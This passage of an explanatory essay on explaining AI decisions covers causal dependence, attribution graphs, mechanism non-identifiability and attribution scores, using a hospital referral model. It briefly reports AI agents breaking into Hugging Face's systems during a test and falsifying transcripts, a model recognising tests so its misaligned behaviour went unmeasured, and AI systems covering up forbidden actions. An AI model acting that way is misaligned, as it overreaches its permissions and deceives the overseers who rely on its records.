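# Explaining which contextual factors an AI decision depended on when its causal chain cannot be followed

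## What does it mean to say that a decision depended on something in the context?

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence study why AI systems produce the outputs they do. Much of their work concerns contextual factors, which are pieces of the input, or properties of the situation it describes, that could change the system's decision. Researchers can often show that such a factor mattered even when they cannot follow how the system got from the factor to the decision. But "mattered" can mean several different things, and how much they have explained depends on which one they mean.

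Suppose a hospital uses a model to mark incoming referrals as urgent or routine. One referral is for a patient over 70 with a fever, and the family doctor has attached a note from a worried relative asking for an early appointment. The model marks the referral urgent. That decision may have depended on the fever, the patient's age, the note, or some combination of them.

### From referral to decision

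The model is a neural network, which is to say a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Software first turns the words of the referral into numbers. The network's first layer multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products and puts the sums through a simple fixed function. The next layer does the same to the results with weights of its own. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as a recursion, which in slightly simplified notation is

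a₀ = x, aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁), y = aₙ,

where x is the input, fₖ is the calculation in layer k, and y is what comes out of the last of the n layers. The numbers in between are the network's activations. Suppose that y lies between 0 and 1 and that the hospital's software marks a referral urgent whenever y exceeds 0.5.

The rule that this calculation follows came from training, and nobody wrote it down. The developers chose the number and kind of layers and gathered past referrals that clinicians had labelled. A training program then ran the network on these referrals, measured how far its outputs were from the clinicians' labels, and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The final weights determine an output for every possible referral, so in that sense there is a rule. But it consists of perhaps millions of numbers, and nothing in the training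 ensures that it resembles the clinicians' reasoning. If relatives' notes happened to accompany urgent cases in the old referrals, the network could have reduced its error by responding to the notes.

A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to continue text, also works in layers, but it produces its answer a small piece at a time and usually picks each piece partly by chance. Given the same referral twice, it may answer "urgent" once and "routine" once. So any claim about what its decision depended on has to be a claim about probabilities.

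### Association, dependence and the causal chain

Someone who says that the note had something to do with the decision might be making any of three claims. The weakest is an association, that notes and urgent marks go together across many referrals. The second is that the decision on this referral depended on the note, meaning that without the note, and with everything else the same, the model would have decided differently or with a different probability. The strongest describes the causal chain, which is the steps inside the model by which the note led to the decision.

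A factor can be associated with a decision that does not depend on it. Suppose the model marks a referral urgent if the patient has a fever and ignores everything else, and relatives tend to write when the patient is feverish. Of 1,000 referrals, 200 come with a relative's note, and 160 of those patients have a fever. Of the 800 patients without a note, 240 have a fever. The model therefore marks 80% of the referrals with notes urgent, and 30% of the others. Deleting the note from any of the 200 letters would not change the output, but an auditor who saw only these two percentages might well conclude that worried relatives get patients seen sooner.

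*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an extreme case in which an input perfectly predicts the output of a function that never uses it. The function has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and returns the first: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the two inputs always agree, and each value occurs half the time. The output is therefore always 1 when x₂ is observed to be 1. But if we set x₂ to 1 and let x₁ vary as it usually does, the average output is 1/2, the same as without the intervention.

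When a factor and a decision are correlated but neither causes the other, they usually share a common cause, such as fever in the hospital's figures, and the investigator may not have measured it. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) try to identify which features of an image that a person could name, such as an effusion on a chest X-ray, affect a model's prediction. In their graphs, a one-way arrow runs from a feature to a prediction it helps to cause, and a two-headed arrow joins a feature and a prediction that only share an unmeasured cause.

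Whether a decision depends on a feature can also vary from case to case. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes a feature that makes no difference to a function f anywhere from one that makes no difference near a particular input. For a feature to be irrelevant everywhere, |f(x) − f(x′)| must be zero for every pair of inputs x and x′ that differ in that feature alone. A feature that fails this test can still make no difference in a particular case. The patient's age might change a borderline referral but make no difference when the temperature is 40 degrees. Showing that the model uses age therefore does not show that this decision depended on age.

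Now suppose instead that the model does respond to notes. The auditor deletes the note from the original referral and runs the model again. The output falls from 0.62 to 0.41, which changes the decision from urgent to routine. The decision therefore depended on the note, but the auditor still doesn't know how. The network may respond to the phrase "getting worse", to any mention of a family member, or to the note only in combination with the patient's age. All of these explanations fit the two runs, and the network is too large for anyone to simply look up which is right.

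Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction using a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The question on the lowest rung is whether A is associated with B, on the next whether changing A changes B, and on the highest whether changing A would have changed B for this particular input. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the rung above. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers alter its activations and it refuses more often, they can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism.

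### Woodward's account of causes

James Woodward's interventionist account gives an auditor a way to distinguish a cause of a decision from a mere sign of one. As formulated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability distribution of E. Explaining E then requires the actual value of C, a generalisation that connects C to E, and an indication of how E would change if C took other values. Woodward (1997) described this as answering "what if things had been different" questions. The requirement excludes irrelevant factors, such as birth control pills taken by a man. The pills do not explain why he doesn't become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

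A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm, because low atmospheric pressure causes both. Even this intervention can mislead if the experimenter checks the weather first and pushes the needle only on bad days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions that Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set for an intervention, and they also apply to the referral. The auditor's edit must by itself determine whether the note is present. It must not affect the decision by another route, as it would if it also deleted the line that gives the patient's temperature. It must not result from something that independently affects the decision, as when a clerk removes notes only from the milder cases. It must also leave the other influences on the decision unchanged.

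Critics object that this account is circular because its conditions already refer to causes, and they are right that nobody could use it to define causation in non-causal terms. The circularity does no harm here, because the auditor needs to know only what the edit did to the letter. The auditor can know that without knowing whether the note influences the model, which is what the test is meant to find out.

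On this account, the auditor who saw the output fall already has causal information, whatever the mechanism turns out to be. Medicine often relies on such information. A randomised trial, for example, can support the claim that a drug causes recovery even if no one knows how the drug works. Some philosophers ask for more than this. Stuart Glennan holds, roughly, that X causes Y when a mechanism connects them, and Carl Craver regards an account that leaves out relevant detail of the mechanism as a mere sketch. He says this even of the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse, which gave a role to channels opening and closing in the cell membrane without specifying the molecular mechanism that opens and closes them. Others reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. For a computer model, if the output changes with the note, no one doubts that a mechanism connects them, namely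 the arithmetic of the network. The dispute is only about whether an account that skips the arithmetic explains enough, and that depends on what the explanation is for.

A test that changes one factor at a time can miss causes that are redundant. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of grass watered by both rain and a sprinkler. Both cause the grass to be wet, but removing only one leaves it wet. The same could happen with a referral model that marks patients as urgent if they have a fever or are over 70. If a patient has a fever and is over 70, only removing both factors changes the decision. An interventionist can deal with this by combining interventions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a geneticist who suspects that a second gene acts as a backup first disables the backup and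 then varies the gene of interest. Still, "the decision did not depend on the fever", taken strictly, can be true even when the fever was sufficient for the decision.

### Why this rather than that

Even a complete list of the factors a decision depended on may not answer the question someone asked. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and concluded that people ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unspoken. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well.

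The explanation of the referral also depends on the foil. Suppose that the model marks a patient urgent only when the fever, the age and the note are all present. The decision then depended on each of them, and none is more *the* explanation than the others. But age explains why this patient is urgent while a 45-year-old with the same fever and a similar note is routine. The note, which is new, explains why the patient is urgent today when last week's referral, with the same fever, was routine. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) formally defines what counts as a cause when someone asks why an algorithm produced different outputs on two occasions. Lee and colleagues likewise treat a why-question as ambiguous until someone has specified the alternative. For example, the answer to why growth in the United States is 2% may be different when people had expected 5% than when growth elsewhere is negative.

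Miller distinguishes the foil, which is an alternative outcome, from the counterfactual, which is an alternative to the cause. In the letter example, "routine" is a foil and the same letter without the note is a counterfactual. An investigator needs the foil to define the question and the counterfactual to test an answer.

Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. Miller gives the example of a program that classifies arthropods and labels an image as a beetle. Six legs are enough to explain why it did not choose "spider", though other features also make the arthropod a beetle. Miller adds that people can give a sound explanation without the complete causal chain. Most adults can tell a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops, though the causes go back to the Big Bang. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whose work Miller discusses, deny that every why-question has an implicit foil.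 Some people, often out of curiosity, want to know how a plain fact came about, and Van Bouwel and Weber hold that this calls for an unbroken causal chain. If they are right, someone could legitimately ask how the referral came about, and no list of the factors it depended on would answer the question.

### Causes of the decision, causes in the world, and reasons

A cause of a model's decision need not be a cause of the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's postcode to predict default. Changing the postcode on the form changes the prediction, so the postcode is a cause of the prediction. But living at that postcode may not cause anyone to default. The postcode may only be correlated with the actual causes, such as local incomes and job losses. Janzing and colleagues mark this distinction by using one symbol for the true feature of a person or object and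 another for the value fed into the algorithm. An intervention on the input changes that value but not the true feature.

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, shows that the factors a model's prediction depends on can differ from the causes of the outcome it predicts. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service, with known causes of renewal, and trained a model to predict who would renew. Reported bugs raised the model's prediction, although in the simulation reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and running into bugs made it less likely. The model had no direct measure of how much customers needed the product, and those who needed it more used it more, reported more bugs and renewed more often. Discounts lowered the prediction, although they slightly increased renewal in the simulation. A finance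 team can use such a model to forecast revenue, but a team trying to increase renewals cannot tell from it what to change.

Under some conditions, the features that change a model's prediction are also causes of the outcome in the world. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) measure how much a model's prediction changes when a feature goes from 0 to 1 with the other features held constant, and average that change over a dataset. They prove that the average is nonzero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that there are no unobserved variables, no input is a consequence of the outcome, the independences in the data match the causal structure, and the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data exactly. A lender who cannot see which applicants are about to lose their jobs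 is far from meeting these conditions. The hospital probably is too, so if an age over 70 raises the model's output, that shows how the model treats age but does not yet establish anything about illness.

The lender's case also shows why it matters whether a claim is about dependence or association. Raskutti and colleagues point out that demographic parity, a fairness standard that requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as ethnicity, concerns association. A lender who deletes ethnicity from the form ensures that the output does not depend on that entry, but the output may still be associated with ethnicity through the postcode.

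A cause of a decision is not necessarily a good reason for it. Miller uses "justification" for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made. A doctor could defend marking the referral urgent by citing the fever and the patient's age, and that defence might be medically sound even if the model would have marked the referral routine without the relative's note. The note would then be a cause of the decision and perhaps a weak reason for it. A cause can also be a good reason, as the fever would be if the decision depended on it.

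The English word "why" makes them easy to confuse. Miller borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett a distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to roll. Saying what the referral depended on answers "how come?". The hospital can answer "what for?", since it adopted the model for some purpose and can say whether marking this case urgent serves it. Miller also observes that people giving an explanation may care more about winning trust than conveying the true cause, and may then prefer a less likely explanation because it is more convincing. The family doctor would find the fever and the patient's age a persuasive explanation, whether or not the model's decision depended on them.

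## Why can the chain of causes inside the model not be followed?

The auditor at the hospital knows that deleting the relative's note lowered the model's output from 0.62 to 0.41, but not how. Although every step from letter to output is ordinary arithmetic, people may be unable to follow the causal chain for quite different reasons. Some do not have the model, or have no record of what it did. Others have a complete record that is too large to understand. Others can summarise the record, but find that several incompatible summaries fit it equally well. A better contract with the model's supplier might get the auditor the record, but would not make it easier to understand.

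### When the record is missing

Many companies let customers use a model over the internet but keep its weights private. With such a model, the hospital can send letters and read the answers, but neither it nor outside researchers can see the activations in between. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that partly reveals the steps a model took and works on popular open-weights models, whose weights anyone can download.

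Developers can lose access to a model too. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. So the investigators could not run that model again with a changed context or examine its activations. The transcripts were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated, always on a small scale, and it could not rule out better forgeries it had missed.

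An LLM chooses each piece of text partly by chance, in a step outside the network itself. An investigator who has the weights and the full text, including every piece the model chose, can feed that text back through the network and recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines. But if the hospital saved only the word "urgent" and discarded the reasoning that the model wrote before it, nobody can recover that reasoning, because a second run may reach the same word through different reasoning. Also, if the model gave "urgent" a probability of 0.7 and "routine" 0.3, the activations explain those probabilities, but nothing in the network explains why the random draw produced "urgent".

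### A record too large to read

Even when a supplier discloses everything about a model, the chain of causes inside it can be hard to follow. This difficulty already appears in networks far smaller than large language models, which have billions of parameters, or weights. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes work at the Alignment Research Center on networks that perform simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest network the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next largest on which they spent substantial effort has 432, and they failed to fully understand it. Full understanding is a demanding standard, and one could know a good deal about the larger network without meeting it. Its 432 parameters would fit on a single page, and a patient person could work through the arithmetic by hand, but the researchers lack a shorter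 description of what the arithmetic achieves.

A shorter description needs parts that mean something, and neurons are the natural candidates. Each layer of a typical LLM contains an attention component, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Neurons are units inside the MLP that each produce a single number. If one neuron were active whenever a letter mentioned fever and another whenever a relative had written, the auditor could start to trace the note's effect by watching them.

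Researchers have long believed that few neurons represent a single concept. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls neurons that represent several unrelated concepts polysemantic. It says one cause is thought to be superposition, in which the network spreads each concept across many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

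A toy case with two neurons and three concepts shows how this could work. Suppose fever changes the two neurons' activations by (1, 0), old age by (−0.5, 0.87) and a relative's note by (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these changes point 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, later layers can identify it from the two activations together, but someone who looks only at the first neuron cannot tell old age from the note, because both change it by −0.5. If the patient is old *and* a relative has written, the changes add up to (−1, 0), the exact opposite of fever. The network can still work well if these two concepts rarely occur together, but its neurons will be hard for a person to interpret.

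Some researchers now think the field exaggerated this problem. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the best-known examples of superposition were misread. On this view, a neuron that seems to respond to an arbitrary mixture of things usually began by detecting one thing and then extended to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the open-weights model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the strongly positive or strongly negative end of a neuron's range) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the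 new percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single function.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on a related model. On each pass through the network they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. AI research agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles what the neuron responds to. Tigges and colleagues still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons. In a reply to the Goodfire work, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the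 results hold for their unpublished architectures, but expects at least some to carry over.

If Goodfire is right, the auditor gains terms for describing what happens inside the model. That would be a large step, but it would not be enough to explain the referral. Thousands of neurons may still matter for one letter, and an explanation has to include how they affect each other.

### Parts that compensate for one another

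Switching off part of a neural network to find out what it does can give a misleading answer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they switched off an attention layer in a language model while it recalled facts, another layer would compensate.

Suppose two layers add to a score for "urgent", and the model answers "urgent" when the total is above 2. Layer 10 adds 3 and layer 12 adds 1, for a total of 4. A researcher switches off layer 10. Layer 12 now receives a different input and adds 3.5, so the total falls by only 0.5 and the answer stays the same. This small drop understates layer 10's contribution, which was three quarters of the original score. To see that contribution, the researcher must switch off layer 10 while holding layer 12 at its original value of 1. The total then drops to 1 and the answer changes. In a real network, the researcher first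 has to discover which of the many later parts to hold fixed.

Training with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, encourages the network to develop backups, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair even in models trained without it. They also found late MLP layers that reduce the score of whichever continuation currently scores highest. If an earlier part that favoured that continuation is removed, such a layer may reduce the score by less, which would also hide the effect of the removal. But they found that switching off a layer affected only a small number of later layers, which makes the chain easier to trace by limiting where a researcher must look for compensation.

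Self-repair inside the network resembles the case of the patient who has a fever and is also over 70, where either fact alone would have been enough for an urgent mark. It does not undermine the auditor's own test of deleting the note, because the auditor wants to know how the model responds to a letter without the note, and any compensation inside the network is part of that response.

### Tracing one answer with an attribution graph

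Because neurons are hard to read and switching off parts of a network can mislead, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a more readable stand-in for the network and traced the steps in the stand-in. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a model took to produce one piece of text from one prompt.

The researchers begin by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs of the model under study. Training rewards the transcoder for reproducing the MLPs' outputs accurately while keeping few of its units, called features, active at a time. Keeping few active encourages each feature to stand for something a person can recognise, such as being inside an acronym. Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers trained transcoders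 with between 300,000 and 10 million features for an 18-layer test model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives what the researchers call a replacement model. In a test that left out easy cases, using only prompts where the original 18-layer model was right but less than 80% confident, the best replacement model chose the same next piece of text 50% of the time. A model that matches the original only half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers make a special version for each prompt. At every point, they add the difference between the real MLPs' output and the transcoder's output as an error term. They also keep the attention patterns, which determine where each position draws information from, as they were in the original run. The adjusted model then gives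 exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple multiplication. If feature s has activation aₛ, and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection from s to a later feature t, then the graph contains an arrow from s to t with the value

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ.

Suppose a "fever" feature has activation 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "needs prompt care" feature. The arrow between them has the value 4 × 0.5 = 2. A "symptoms improving" feature with activation 2 and a connection of −0.25 adds an arrow of −0.5. If no other arrows lead to the "needs prompt care" feature, it receives 1.5 and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. Every feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming arrows, so a researcher can trace the answer back to the words of the prompt.

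Such a graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so a pruning program keeps only the features and arrows that most influence the answer. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes (the features, words and error terms that the arrows connect) and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. The researchers examine them in an interactive display, group similar features and name the groups. They then test the account by altering features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph implies. The results generally matched the broad pattern of the graphs, with some deviations.

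In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features for writing that word's first letter in the right place, and then to a feature for "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym already has its N. Ameisen and colleagues also traced how the model adds small numbers. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits, as Willison reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

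These are real pieces of causal chains, but Knowledge Atlas, an online collection of research notes, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts. It adds that they are hard to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output. Published examples are therefore a poor guide to what an auditor should expect when examining a referral because someone complained about it. Each graph also covers only one piece of text. If an LLM writes a page of reasoning before it marks the referral urgent, the full chain runs through hundreds of graphs.

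The error terms leave another gap. They make the adjusted model's output match the original's, but they are just numbers with no arrows leading into them. A researcher who traces the causes back to an error term therefore can't tell whether the note affected it.

The fixed attention patterns matter even more for someone interested in context, because the graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. In the acronym example, the graph shows almost no influence from the word "National" on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected the attention patterns, which are fixed in the graph. The same could happen with the referral. Suppose the words "getting worse" in the relative's note make the model draw more heavily on the line with the patient's temperature. The graph would show a strong path from the temperature to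 "urgent" and almost nothing from the note. An auditor who relied on the graph would conclude that the note had no influence, although deleting the note would show that the decision depended on it.

### When several mechanisms fit

Ameisen and colleagues point out that the adjusted model in an attribution graph may use different mechanisms from the original model, even though its output matches the original's exactly on the graph's prompt. This is an example of a more general problem that occurs even in small networks.

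A controller that turns on a staircase light only when exactly one of its two switches is up could work in at least two ways. It could check whether at least one switch is up and whether both are, and turn on the light if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Or it could check for "left up, right down" and for "right up, left down", and turn on the light if it finds either. Both procedures give the right result for every setting of the switches, so nobody can tell them apart by watching the switches and the light. Looking inside the controller for the intermediate results might show which procedure it uses.

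Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that hope in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on logical functions of this kind and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits, meaning subsets of the network's parts, could each reproduce the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms passed the tests for matching the network's internal causes, and one algorithm could match different sets of directions in the network's activations. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if ideal data would leave only one possible value for it. Méloux and colleagues conclude that a network's mechanism is not identifiable by the standards that researchers in this field commonly use.

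Those standards include causal abstraction, a way of stating precisely that a network implements an algorithm. The researcher supplies a map that converts the network's activations into the algorithm's intermediate results. Under that map, the network implements the algorithm if changing an intermediate result inside the network changes the output as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. The claim that a network implements an algorithm would then be true of every such pair, and therefore uninformative.

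The result makes sense because activations early in a network usually still contain all the information in the letter. A powerful enough map could compute from them whether the patient is over 70 *and* feverish, even if the network never combines the two facts. The researcher would then seem to find the combination in the network, when the map had computed it.

The usual reply is to restrict the map. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which take weighted sums of activations, because they believe that networks represent concepts in that form. A weighted sum can compute little by itself, so a search for an intermediate result with a linear map can fail, which makes success informative. Each layer of a network also begins with weighted sums, so the next layer can directly use whatever a linear map can pick out. If only an elaborate map can recover some information, the network may not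 be able to use it at that point.

This reply seems good to me, but it makes every claim about a mechanism depend on an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues accept that such assumptions give the claims content again. But they worry that once the requirement of linearity is dropped, there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be in exchange for a better fit. A restriction may also leave more than one explanation, given how many Méloux and colleagues found in their tiny networks.

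Different accounts of a mechanism can still give the same relationship between input and output. The two procedures for the staircase light differ in their intermediate steps, but flipping a switch has the same effect on the light in both. Likewise, any account of the referral model's mechanism that fits the model must reproduce the fall from 0.62 to 0.41.

Worse, an explanation may describe nothing the network learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that a standard analysis linked parts of its brain to human emotions, because the analysis made so many comparisons that some gave positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods for explaining networks likewise produce plausible explanations of networks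 whose weights are still random. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against definite alternatives. The auditor's sensible first check would be to run the same method on an untrained copy of the referral model. If the method explains the note's role just as convincingly there, the original explanation is weak evidence about the trained model.

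### Never, or not yet?

Two of the leading teams in the field have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. One of them, Google DeepMind's team, announced this change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues. They were disappointed by progress on complete reverse-engineering, including their own. Their reasons include superposition, self-repair, and approximation errors that show "no signs of going away" when researchers rewrite activations as features. Models had also begun to work by sampling long sequences of text and calling outside tools, a process far more complicated to explain than producing a single answer.

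The team also changed direction because partial understanding had proved useful. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate was 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to roughly 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the change, Nanda stresses that a single pair of prompts was enough and that the ambitious methods contributed nothing. The researchers had evidence that the behaviour depended on signs of a test, but didn't know the steps by which those signs affected it. The written announcement cautions that in such experiments it is hard to verify that the behaviour changed because the model no longer recognised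 the test, and not because of a side effect of the intervention.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Another is a run of incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on finding out "what contextual factors drove" a model's decisions. The team is also working on inspecting activations directly, and Anthropic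 researchers have built tools for this that turn activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them.

Neither team has shown that full understanding is impossible. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out success with more time and investment, and call reverse-engineering one bet among several. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is still a good bet, since researchers keep finding simpler circuits that match networks' behaviour more rigorously, and knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is really happening. The two sides disagree partly about how to measure progress. The DeepMind team wants to judge ambitious work by whether it helps with practical tasks. Hilton wants researchers to fully understand slightly complex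 models first, and thinks the field has put too little effort into this compared with partly understanding enormous ones.

Whether the chain can ever be followed depends on the obstacle. If a company has deleted a model or its transcripts, no one can recover the chain behind a past decision, though the company could keep better records of future ones. The size of a model seems to be a temporary obstacle. Tigges and colleagues already use AI agents to describe neurons, and agents can examine far more of a network than people can. But if the resulting description is too long for a person to read, an auditor would have to trust the AI system that read it.

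When several mechanisms fit, researchers cannot identify the real one through more work alone. They also have to agree on what a description of a mechanism may contain, for instance that each intermediate result must be in a form the next layer can use. Such a rule allows a definite answer to a question like "did the network combine the note with the patient's age before it reached its decision?" Otherwise, Sutter and colleagues' proof applies, and researchers who use a complex enough map will find that combination in any network.

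## How do scoring methods rank the factors, and what do the scores leave out?

Even when nobody can follow the steps inside the referral model, attribution methods can give each factor in the letter a number, called an attribution score, for how much it contributed to the output. For one letter, the scores might be 0.4 for the fever, 0.4 for the patient's age and 0 for the relative's note. In small cases a reader can calculate the scores by hand, and doing so shows that they may reveal little about what would happen if a factor changed.

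### Dividing the output among the factors

The best-known scores come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group earns together among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. SHAP treats the factors as the members and gives each a share of the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a comparison input, called the baseline.

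Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, write the score of factor j in a form that simplifies to

φⱼ = Σ_J [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ].

The number of factors is d. The sum runs over every group J of factors that leaves out j, including the empty group, and |J| is the number of factors in J. The value v(J) is the model's output when the factors in J are set as in this letter and all the others as in the baseline, so the second bracket is what j adds to the output when it joins J. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings of the factors in which exactly the members of J come before j (3! means 3 × 2 × 1). The formula therefore introduces the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what j adds.

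Suppose the model follows the "both rule", giving "urgent" a probability of 0.9 if the patient has a fever *and* is over 70, and 0.1 otherwise. The baseline is a younger patient without a fever. If the fever is added first, the probability stays at 0.1, so the fever adds nothing. If it is added after age, the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the fever adds 0.8. The fever's score is the average, 0.4. Age also gets 0.4, and the two scores add up to the whole difference of 0.8.

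Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, divides up the same difference using slopes. It imagines the baseline changing gradually into the real input and keeps track of how strongly the output responds to each factor along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In this formula, f is the model, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and xⱼ and x′ⱼ are the values of factor j in each. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The gradient ∂f/∂xⱼ is how fast the output rises at a given point on the path as factor j alone increases. The integral averages this gradient over the path, and the formula multiplies the average by xⱼ − x′ⱼ, the change in factor j from the baseline to the real input.

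To apply this to the both rule, we can measure fever on a scale from 0 (a normal temperature) to 1 (this patient's temperature), and age in the same way. The smooth function f = 0.1 + 0.8x₁x₂ matches the rule whenever each factor is at 0 or 1. Its slope with respect to fever is 0.8x₂, which rises steadily from 0 to 0.8 along the path. The average slope is 0.4, so fever gets the same score as before.

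### Fitting a formula to random deletions

Calculating exact Shapley values for a long text takes a lot of computing power, because even 20 sentences form more than a million groups. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) score the sentences an LLM has read by deleting some at random and fitting a simple formula to the results.

Suppose an LLM has read a patient's file and written an answer. ContextCite makes a shortened file by keeping or deleting each sentence with equal chance. It then computes the probability p that the LLM would give its *original* answer after reading the shortened file, and converts p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a straight-line formula could otherwise predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. After repeating this with other random deletions, it fits

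log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

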